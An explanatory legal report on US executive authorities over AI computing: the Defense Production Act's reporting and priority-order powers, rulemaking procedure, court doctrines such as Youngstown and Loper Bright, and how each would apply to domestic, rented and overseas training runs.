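# US Executive Powers over AI Computing without New Legislation

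## How a president can bind companies without a new law

The US president and federal agencies hold powers over industry, trade and energy that they could apply to the computers used for artificial intelligence. Congress granted these powers for other purposes, some of them decades ago. It has passed no law on large AI training runs, and in October 2026 the country had no single federal statute on the development or use of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). An administration that wants to know what AI companies are building, or to restrain them, therefore has to use the older statutes. The four most important bodies of law are the Defense Production Act (industrial production for national defense), the Export Control Reform Act (goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners), the International Emergency Economic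 Powers Act (dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency) and federal electricity law.

### Why regulators look to compute

Most proposals of this kind target compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The term covers the chips, the clusters that link them and the operations they perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make compute a practical target. A large training run (the computation that produces a model) is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of electricity. A government can keep a buyer from getting chips because they are physical objects, but it can hardly do the same with an algorithm or a copied file. Only a few firms can design and make the best chips. Compute is also measurable, since engineers can count the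 operations.

Computing operations can be counted, so rules can set thresholds for them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on clusters with a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster at the computing threshold would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10^27 operations. Real clusters would take longer because they operate well below full speed.

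It is less clear how far a government can trust the count. The 2024 paper called computing power easy to measure, report and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more doubtful, because the existing American and European thresholds rely on companies' own reports, with no independent technical check, and a developer might stay under a threshold by splitting a run across several sites. A fixed threshold also soon becomes outdated when the computation in leading training runs doubles roughly every six months. Even after finding a data center, officials need the owner's records, or a way to check them, to know which models are inside it.

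A compute rule can have any of four aims, which require very different legal authority. A government may want to know that a training run is happening, which takes only a report. It may want to inspect the run, with access to records, premises or the model itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. It may want to license training, so that nobody starts a large run without permission. Or it may want to stop a run already under way. A statute that authorizes a reporting duty may not authorize a halt. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, could help with all four aims. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes them as possible record keepers, verifiers of what their customers do, and enforcers.

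Three test cases, put to every power in turn, show where each one stops.

- **Domestic run:** a US company trains a model with 10^27 operations in its own US data center, with no foreign customer or investor involved.
- **Rented cluster:** a US cloud company rents a large cluster on American soil to a foreign customer, who trains a model on it.
- **Overseas data center:** chips of US design run in a data center abroad that serves customers from several countries.

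A domestic training run would probably be the hardest for a president to regulate, because the export and emergency statutes both require a foreign connection.

### Delegated power and the steel seizure

An executive order is an instruction from the president, usually to the executive branch. It can have the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution grants the president or that Congress has delegated to him (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

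An executive order can't bind a private company without an existing legal power behind it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalty, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. His June 2026 order on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) set up a voluntary review framework. A commentary in Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have made the review a condition of release without a statute authorizing it.

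The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman signed the order, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The Secretary immediately told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest and sued. A district court enjoined the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled on June 2.

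Justice Black's majority opinion relied on the absence of a statute authorizing the seizure. Two acts of Congress allowed a president to take property, but the government conceded that it had not met the conditions of either. One was the Defense Production Act, whose seizure procedure the government had called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". (Congress has since let that part of the Act lapse.) In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes. Truman's belief that a stoppage would endanger the troops did not give him authority to act without a statute.

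But his order was in effect for eight weeks. A company that receives an order of doubtful legality has to comply or quickly challenge it in court, and eight weeks is a long time for a firm in the middle of a training run.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about them. If Congress has authorized the act, courts strongly presume it is valid. If Congress has been silent, the act falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends a good deal on events. If Congress has shown a contrary will, the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any the Constitution gives Congress on the subject, and he will usually lose. White House lawyers planning action on AI computing will therefore look for a statute whose text covers it. Without one, an order to halt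 a domestic training run would resemble the steel seizure, since in both cases a president takes control of private facilities inside the country because he judges that national security requires it.

### From an order to a binding duty

Once a statute is in place, an agency still has to use it to impose a duty on someone, which can take from a day to several years.

The least burdensome tool is a demand for information. An agency that has been given the power by Congress can send a subpoena or questionnaire to a single company within days and expect an answer within weeks. If the company refuses a subpoena, it can usually make the government go to court to enforce it, which adds months.

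The government can also restrict a single company by letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for the transactions it specifies. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a license to send certain chips to China and Russia. Nobody outside the government had a chance to comment first. The drawback for the government is that such a letter binds only the company that receives it.

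An agency normally binds a whole industry by writing a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In the ordinary procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (sixty days is common), answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least thirty days later. If the rule is significant, the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, reviews both the proposal and the final text, and each review can last three months. A year from proposal to final rule is quick for anything contested. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considered this too slow for the pace of AI and urged Congress to exempt any future licensing of models from both the comment procedure and the OIRA review.

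Two of the Act's exceptions could let an agency skip notice and comment. The first is for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies usually argue that proposing the rule publicly would defeat it, for instance because sellers would rush to ship chips before the restriction began. Courts read this exception narrowly and are skeptical of an agency that claims urgency after knowing about the problem for a year. The second covers military and foreign affairs functions. Several appeals courts require the agency to show that public debate would do real damage abroad, which is much easier for a rule about an overseas data center than for one about a domestic training run. Both exceptions shorten the procedure without adding to the agency's powers under the underlying statute.

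An agency that can use an exception will often issue an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency takes comments. BIS announced one on October 17, 2023, for chips that Nvidia had modified to stay within the 2022 limits, and according to the Institute, BIS also waived the thirty-day wait. BIS can do this more easily than most agencies because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its export rules from most of the 1946 procedure.

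Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also needs clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The agency must publish a notice and take comments for sixty days, then send the request to the budget office and take comments for another thirty. The process often takes six months or more. Without clearance, the agency cannot penalize anyone for refusing to answer.

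Only a handful of companies train the largest models, but the budget office's regulations presume that questions to all or most of an industry involve ten or more persons, however few firms the industry has. An agency that wrote to only nine companies could therefore still need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. To avoid the delay of ordinary clearance, it can ask the budget office for emergency clearance, which lasts up to 180 days, or investigate a particular company, which the Act does not cover.

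Executive Order 14110 shows how the choice of legal route can affect how soon companies must comply. For developers of the largest models, the order relied on the information power in the Defense Production Act. By January 29, 2024, three months after the order, the Commerce Department had begun to require reports from them without publishing a rule. For cloud companies with foreign customers, the order relied on the emergency statute and ordinary rulemaking, and by that date the department had only proposed a rule.

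### How courts test the result

A company can challenge such a measure by suing the agency or the officials who carry it out. Courts cannot directly review the president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Richards explains, but they can set aside what an agency does to implement his order. The dispute is then mostly about what the statute means.

For forty years the government had an advantage in that argument, because judges accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. This practice was known as Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing businesses objected to costs that a federal fisheries agency imposed on them. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute allows. The Congressional Research Service's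 *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Court based this on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Congress can still explicitly give the executive discretion. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president gather whatever information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The ruling does more to weaken measures that depend on interpreting an old statutory term broadly enough to cover something new.

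Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authority from Congress; a merely plausible reading of general language is not enough. The Supreme Court invoked the doctrine in 2023 against President Biden's cancellation of student loans. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, six justices held that a statutory power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied the major questions doctrine, on the ground that a reasonable reader would expect Congress to hand over its power of the purse "clearly" if at all, as Venable (2026) summarizes the opinion. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text.

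The disagreement matters for AI computing because the government had argued that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both claims, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). He could cite the student-loan case on emergencies, but he spoke for only three justices on foreign affairs, so whether the doctrine applies there remains open.

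If that is right, the doctrine most threatens measures that restrict AI training inside the United States. A president who read a general power to license AI training into a few broad words of a production statute would be claiming a new power over a very large industry, without a foreign element to help justify it. Requiring a license to export chips to a foreign data center is closer to what BIS has done for years.

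### The 2024 survey and the lesser powers

In a 2024 survey, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether existing powers could support a full system of oversight, which would track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' release. Its short answer was "no". It thought parts of such a system were possible, with tracking easier to support than licensing, and it rated the Defense Production Act, export controls and the emergency statute among the most promising sources of authority. The Institute deliberately erred toward including too much, so its negative answer did not come from a narrow search, although it left out electricity law.

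That judgment was made while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the tariff ruling. Later work offers no stronger basis for a president to license models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* found that no agency had the authority. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) similarly thought that neither the Defense Production Act nor the emergency statute would support compulsory government testing of models before release.

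Procurement is probably the most useful of the lesser powers the survey covers. A 1949 statute lets the president set policy for government purchasing, and presidents have often used it to put conditions on contractors. *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (Burrows and Manuel, 2012) examines this practice. The Institute expected courts to uphold an AI safety clause, but challengers have won injunctions against two of President Biden's contractor rules, on vaccination and the minimum wage, as the Center for American Progress' *The White House* acknowledges. A company can also avoid such a clause by forgoing federal money. The Federal Trade Commission can demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing, which would help the government learn of a domestic run but would not let it license or stop one. The Committee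 on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign stakes in American companies and recommend that the president block them, but it has no such role when a company has no foreign investor. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 appears far stronger as written. In a proclaimed national emergency, it allows the president to close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide band of frequencies, if they could serve as a navigational aid at more than five miles. The Institute thought this definition might arguably cover most AI servers but doubted that courts would accept that reading, and Ball and Frazier dismissed the Act as a basis for compulsory testing.

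## Compelled reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what it needed for national defense from private industry. Most of the Act concerns contracts, materials and money, but section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including those that have no federal contract or foreign investor and are not suspected of wrongdoing. President Biden relied on it in 2024 to question AI developers.

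### The text of the power

Section 705 of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can write a rule for a whole industry, serve a subpoena on one firm, or send out a questionnaire. He can require "any person", including corporations and even state governments, to keep records and submit reports. Officials can also take sworn testimony and inspect books, writings, premises and property. At an AI company, they could inspect the data center and the logs of how many chips ran for how long.

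The President may demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. Congress added that this authority "includes" gathering information for industry studies, which assess whether US industry can support the national defense. The authority lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward. The extra two years are useful because Congress renews the Act only for limited terms, one of which was due to end in September 2025.

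Two conditions limit the power. The president must issue regulations ensuring that, before any inquiry begins, a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. An AI inquiry could probably meet the second condition, since few public bodies hold reliable records of private training runs. This would be harder if developers were already voluntarily giving another agency the test results the inquiry sought.

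A person who willfully refuses to comply commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a very large training run, but the prison term is a serious matter for its executives. A federal district court can also enforce a subpoena and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 lets the president seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to.

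Companies get some protection in return. If a company asks officials to keep its information confidential, they may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Willful disclosure carries the same maximum penalties as refusing to answer. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A cloud company that handed over customer records would have a defense if its customers sued.

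Almost everything else depends on the meaning of "national defense". Congress defined it as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". The term also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". The 1950 definition was much narrower. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, traces how Congress expanded the definition from military and atomic energy operations to energy production, then emergency preparedness, and, after the September 11, 2001 attacks, critical infrastructure.

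### How Biden used it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

The rules covered developers that were working on, or showed an intent to work on, "potential dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they secured those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the results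 had to include any tests of whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, make biological weapons easier to build, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Cluster owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

Commerce was supposed to set technical thresholds for these duties. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

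BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It could move quickly because an earlier president had already delegated the section 705 power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603, and Commerce had passed it on to BIS. BIS also had a standing clearance from the White House budget office for surveys of defense-related industries. It later said it would use that clearance for regular AI reports too, avoiding the months that the Paperwork Reduction Act can add to a new set of questions.

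The proposed rule took much longer. BIS announced it on September 9, 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and published the full text in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. The rule would have turned the single survey into a permanent system. A company would have to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any answers BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

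The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, but they "may not be limited to" those subjects. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointed out how much flexibility this gave BIS, which could change its questions as models improved without writing another rule.

BIS also proposed to change the definition of a large cluster. It kept Biden's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. A company would therefore be unable to avoid the rule by spreading its chips over neighboring buildings if the connections between them were fast enough.

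| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 0 |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS sends its mandatory survey | 88 |
| September 9, 2024 | BIS announces the proposed rule | 315 |
| October 11, 2024 | Public comments close | 347 |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump rescinds the order | 448 |

BIS never made the rule final. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. The comment period had closed only 101 days earlier. Although the survey had become binding within three months of the order, the permanent system was still a proposal almost fifteen months after it.

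### What the thresholds would catch

At full speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to complete 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic for a large run, it needs 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster at the threshold would hold about 100,000 of them. At 8-bit precision the H100 is about twice as fast, and the number would be about 50,000. BIS's text referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the precision, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was above or below the threshold.

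In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said that 10^26 operations was more than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. Developers began passing that threshold within months. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at several times 10^26 operations. xAI's data center in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, almost exactly at the cluster threshold, and had about twice as many chips by early 2025. Developers rarely publish their totals, so figures for 2026 are less certain. But if the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling about every six months, it would have reached a few times 10^27 operations by the autumn of 2026, well over ten times the threshold. Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

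The quarterly schedule also had a gap. Notices were due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. A company that decided on April 16 to start a run immediately would not have had to tell BIS until July 15, and a cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of full speed, could have finished a run of 10^26 operations by mid-May. The duty to report plans six months ahead would have closed most of this gap, since companies usually prepare for months before a run of this size, but it depended on what a company said it was planning. A run of 10^27 operations would have been much harder to miss, because it would take the same cluster more than nine months.

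### Standing reports and one-time surveys

Opposition began before the survey went out. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) describes a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists in the days before the 90-day deadline. Some of the opposition was to the order in general. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. This is more a complaint about presidential power than an argument about the wording of section 705. Other critics raised specific legal problems.

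One question is whether section 705 allows permanent reporting at all. BIS has mostly used it for industrial base assessments, which describe the state of an industry at one point in time. For example, it assessed the American AI industry in 1994 and the information and communications technology supply chain in 2022. The Institute for Law & AI considered it unusual to make companies report indefinitely. It also noted that when the first President Bush reauthorized the Act in 1992, he objected to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House hearing in March 2024, complained there that the new powers had "no logical sunset", according to The Washington Times (2024).

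Bullock replies, in a piece also published by the Institute, that nothing in the Act requires a survey to end. The wording supports him. Congress authorized the president to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and a duty to keep records normally continues over time. Congress also said that the power "includes" industry studies, which makes studies an example of the power and not necessarily its limit. Under the Act's statement of policy, agencies responsible for defense purchasing should "continuously assess" whether industry can meet production needs in peacetime and in emergencies. A statement of policy doesn't grant power, and BIS isn't primarily a purchasing agency, but the phrase makes it difficult to argue that Congress wanted only occasional assessments.

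A challenger would do better to rely on the requirement that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance. If BIS can change its questions every quarter and ask about anything that raises national security concerns, it has arguably not defined a scope. Its stated purpose, an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", is also broad. BIS could have fixed this fairly easily by publishing a list of questions and a new statement of purpose whenever it changed the list. According to Bullock, OpenAI's comment on the proposal similarly asked for standardized questions limited to national security.

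### Whether the information must concern production

The more serious objection is that the Act is about production, while the reports were largely about risk. Chilson (2024) made this case at the March hearing in his testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. The Washington Times reported that he told lawmakers the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, called it unprecedented to demand reports from developers who apparently need not have any government contract. Its sister organization later asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule as an abuse of a Korean War statute, according to a summary of the comment by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024).

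The point about contracts is weak because section 705 applies to "any person". The claim that the Act applies only in emergencies also conflicts with its text, which refers repeatedly to peacetime.

Mehra offers the most careful version of the production argument. She accepts that section 705 is broad on its face, but the information must serve "the enforcement or the administration of this Act", and she reads the Act's purpose as ensuring the availability of goods and services critical to national defense. Presidents have used the Act to speed up defense contracts, build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argues that AI was not in short supply and that Biden's order rested on vague worries about ethics and bias. She draws on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision about the procurement statute, for the requirement of a clear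 "nexus", or connection, between a president's order and the statute's purpose.

Bullock answers that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes with no direct link to military production, such as supplying natural gas to California during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He thinks a legal challenge to the reports would be weak, even if critics have reasonable policy objections. Past practice is limited evidence that a use is lawful, because presidents may have exceeded the Act before without anyone suing. Mehra thinks Biden did so in 2022, when he used the Act to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

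Some of Mehra's criticism is aimed at the wrong part of the order. Section 4.2 required reports on training, security, ownership of weights, dangerous capabilities and computing clusters, not on the discrimination, fraud and lost jobs that Biden wrote about elsewhere. In its 2024 proposal, BIS gave a defense reason for each kind of information. It said makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government had to know which American companies could supply suitable models and whether to encourage more development. BIS said the government needed safety results because an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. The government also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used AI to develop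 weapons.

These reasons are not equally strong. A question about who can supply models to defense contractors is close to an ordinary industry study. A question about whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon has less to do with industrial capacity. The best argument for asking it is that the Act defines national defense to include homeland security, which includes efforts "to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States". A skeptical judge could reply that the definition refers to "programs" for homeland security, and that Commerce had no such program for its questions to support.

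Congress explicitly left the choice of information to the president's "discretion", so a judge should give that choice more weight than an agency's own reading of a vague term. Mehra suggests that the major questions doctrine might still apply, because preparing detailed disclosures could be expensive and could delay products. BIS estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work, roughly the working hours of two and a half employees. Even if the real figure were ten times higher, it would be small for companies of this size.

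Mehra would accept a narrower reporting requirement. She thinks courts would probably uphold an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the president tied it to specific threats from foreign adversaries and actual defense needs. She would also let the president require developers to test their models for hostile uses, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. She opposes computing thresholds and burdensome disclosures because she expects them to slow American companies down. But by her account, a president could lawfully compel much of what Biden wanted to know, at least about security, if he justified the order differently.

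Representative Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat at the March hearing, defended Biden by saying that Congress was doing nothing about AI. But Congress's inaction did not give Biden legal authority, because he needed a statute, as Truman had in the steel seizure case.

### Constitutional objections

Even if section 705 covers the reports, the Constitution still limits what officials can demand and how. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a company might object that a compulsory report violates it. Courts have usually accepted requirements to give agencies factual information for regulatory purposes, such as tax returns. The legal risk is greater when the government demands a company's opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled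 categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Most of what BIS wanted was further from public debate than that. It was factual information, such as the size of a cluster or the result of a test that a company had already run. The answers would also have gone to BIS in confidence, whereas California planned to publish the reports. BIS's legal position would have been weaker if it had asked developers to say how dangerous they thought their models were, or to describe their efforts against "disinformation". It could reduce the risk by asking for existing documents and test results instead of new written statements.

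The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against a demand for reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers had refused the Federal Trade Commission's demand for detailed reports on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that an agency may demand reports, even without suspecting a violation, if the inquiry is within its authority, the request is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A clear question about a training run of more than 10^26 operations would probably pass this test, but a request for everything a company knows about AI safety might be too indefinite. A question outside section 705 would also fail, because it would be outside the agency's authority.

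Although section 705 mentions inspection of premises, inspectors would probably need the company's consent or a warrant to enter a data center. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business if the owner refuses entry. A few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, are exceptions, but AI has no comparable history of regulation. An administrative warrant doesn't require evidence of a crime, but it would give the company's lawyers a chance to contest the scope of the search.

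None of these arguments reached a court. Bullock observed that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the companies required to report, and the leading laboratories had not objected to the principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, to allow more time for answers and secure handling. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted the reports kept confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Section 705 already restricts disclosure, but that doesn't stop hackers, who, as Mace reminded the hearing, had recently got into the email accounts of Commerce staff. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, wanted broader reports, a confidential channel for employees to report concerns, and a registry of large collections of chips. The laboratories' restraint made a lawsuit less likely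 in 2024, but it didn't settle the law, and a company might well fight a more costly or hostile demand.

### Why a reporting power cannot stop a run

Section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect records and property, and take testimony, but it does not let him prohibit, license or delay the activity he is asking about. If a company truthfully notifies BIS that it will start a run of 10^27 operations next month, it has met its obligation and can start the run whether or not BIS approves.

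The injunction power in section 706 doesn't change this. It applies to violations of the Act, and the violation here would be the failure to report. A judge could order the company to answer BIS's questions and punish it for refusing. The government might ask the judge to suspend the training run until the company answered, but the training would still be lawful, so the judge would have good reason to order only the missing report.

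A report could still lead to a restriction, but officials would have to find the authority for it outside section 705. BIS said in its proposal that it wanted the information to decide whether the government needed to act. For example, a quarterly notice might show that a company intended to send chips abroad, and the export rules would then apply. The Act's powers over contracts and materials are also separate from section 705 and have their own limits.

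### The test cases

Section 705 works best for the domestic training run, because the developer is a US company and the run's 10^27 operations are ten times BIS's proposed threshold. BIS could learn about the run in advance, ask about security and test results, demand records and question executives under oath. It could also inspect the site with consent or a warrant. BIS could impose a binding survey within weeks if it had the questions and clearance ready. But it could not make the company wait for permission or order it to stop.

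Under BIS's 2024 proposal, a US cloud company that rented a cluster to a foreign customer would have had to report the cluster, but the customer would probably not have had to report its training run. The proposal covered only US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and individuals located in the United States, which excludes a foreign corporation that logs in from abroad. Biden dealt with foreign customers separately, through the emergency statute. Section 705 is broader than the proposal, however. BIS could use it to ask the cloud company for records of who rented the chips and for how long, provided that it could connect the question to the defense capacity of American industry. Those records might reveal a very large run, but not what kind of model the customer was training.

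Whether BIS could compel reports about an overseas data center depends mostly on who owns it. BIS's proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a US cloud company that directly owned a large cluster in another country would have had to report it. The proposal didn't clearly cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which are legally separate companies. A subpoena would be hard to enforce against a foreign owner with no business in the United States, because section 705 leaves enforcement to a court in a district where the person lives, is found or does business. BIS could still ask the American chip designer for sales records, which might show how many chips went to the data center but not who its customers are or what models they train there.

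## Priority orders, rationing and industry agreements under the Defense Production Act

Title I, Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense and to perform them ahead of any others. It also allows him to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which in some circumstances means deciding how a whole industry shares out what it has. Agencies use the priority power constantly but rarely use the allocation power.

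### How a rated order works

A rated order is a contract or purchase order that carries a government priority rating. The regulations, which BIS administers, provide for two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. It reserves DX for a few programs, such as ballistic missile submarines.

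A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. After a disaster, the deadline can be as short as six hours. If the company accepts, it must rearrange its schedule as needed to deliver on time, and it can't charge the government more than it charges private customers for a comparable order. It must also put the same rating on the orders it places with its suppliers, so one government contract can change the priority of work throughout a supply chain.

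The regulations require a company to turn down a rated order that it can't fill by the date requested, and to offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also refuse a rated order that would delay an equally or higher-rated order it has already accepted.

Other grounds for refusal are optional. A company may decline if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. It may also decline to sell something it makes or acquires only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This exception could matter a good deal for AI because some developers train on their own chips and don't rent them to anyone. But the Commerce Department can override these optional grounds by directing the company to accept the order.

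A company that thinks an order would cause it exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for relief, though it generally has to comply while it waits. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime with the same maximum penalties as refusing to answer under section 705. Title I doesn't cover employment contracts, so the president can't use it to order an engineer to work on a particular model. He also can't use it to control wages or prices unless Congress agrees by joint resolution.

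### Which agencies hold the powers

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divided the Title I powers among six departments. It gave Agriculture authority over food, Health and Human Services over medical supplies, Transportation over civil transport, Defense over water, and Energy over all forms of energy. Commerce has authority over everything else, including chips and cloud services. Commerce has authorized the Pentagon and several other agencies to place rated orders themselves.

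Before any department uses these powers to support a program, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. For example, an order for computers to protect government networks would probably need a determination from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

On September 8, 2026, President Trump gave the Interior and Energy secretaries shared control of the Act's energy powers, which either can use without the other (White House, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Either can also now determine that an energy program serves national defense. If they disagree, the dispute goes to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and also to the National Security Council if it involves military operations or defense infrastructure.

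The same order lets the Interior, Commerce and Energy secretaries each use section 101(c), a separate power to prioritize equipment and services for energy projects. Any of them could move a power plant's turbine order ahead of a data center's after finding that the turbines were scarce and essential to building energy facilities, and that the plant could not reasonably be built otherwise. The September order leaves authority over chips with Commerce.

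### An order for cloud capacity

Suppose Homeland Security needs 20,000 AI chips for 60 days to search government software for security flaws. A developer has rented all 100,000 chips in a cloud company's cluster for a training run that should take 100 days. Homeland Security places a DO order just before the run starts. Since the cloud company sells this service to others, it has no obvious ground to refuse the order and has to accept it within three weeks.

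The developer then loses a fifth of its chips. If its speed falls in proportion, it does 48 days' worth of work in the first 60 days and needs another 52 days to finish, so the run takes 112 days. The delay could be longer, because engineers would have to reorganize the run around a smaller cluster. The developer would be unlikely to recover damages from the cloud company, because section 707 protects companies that break private contracts to comply with the Act.

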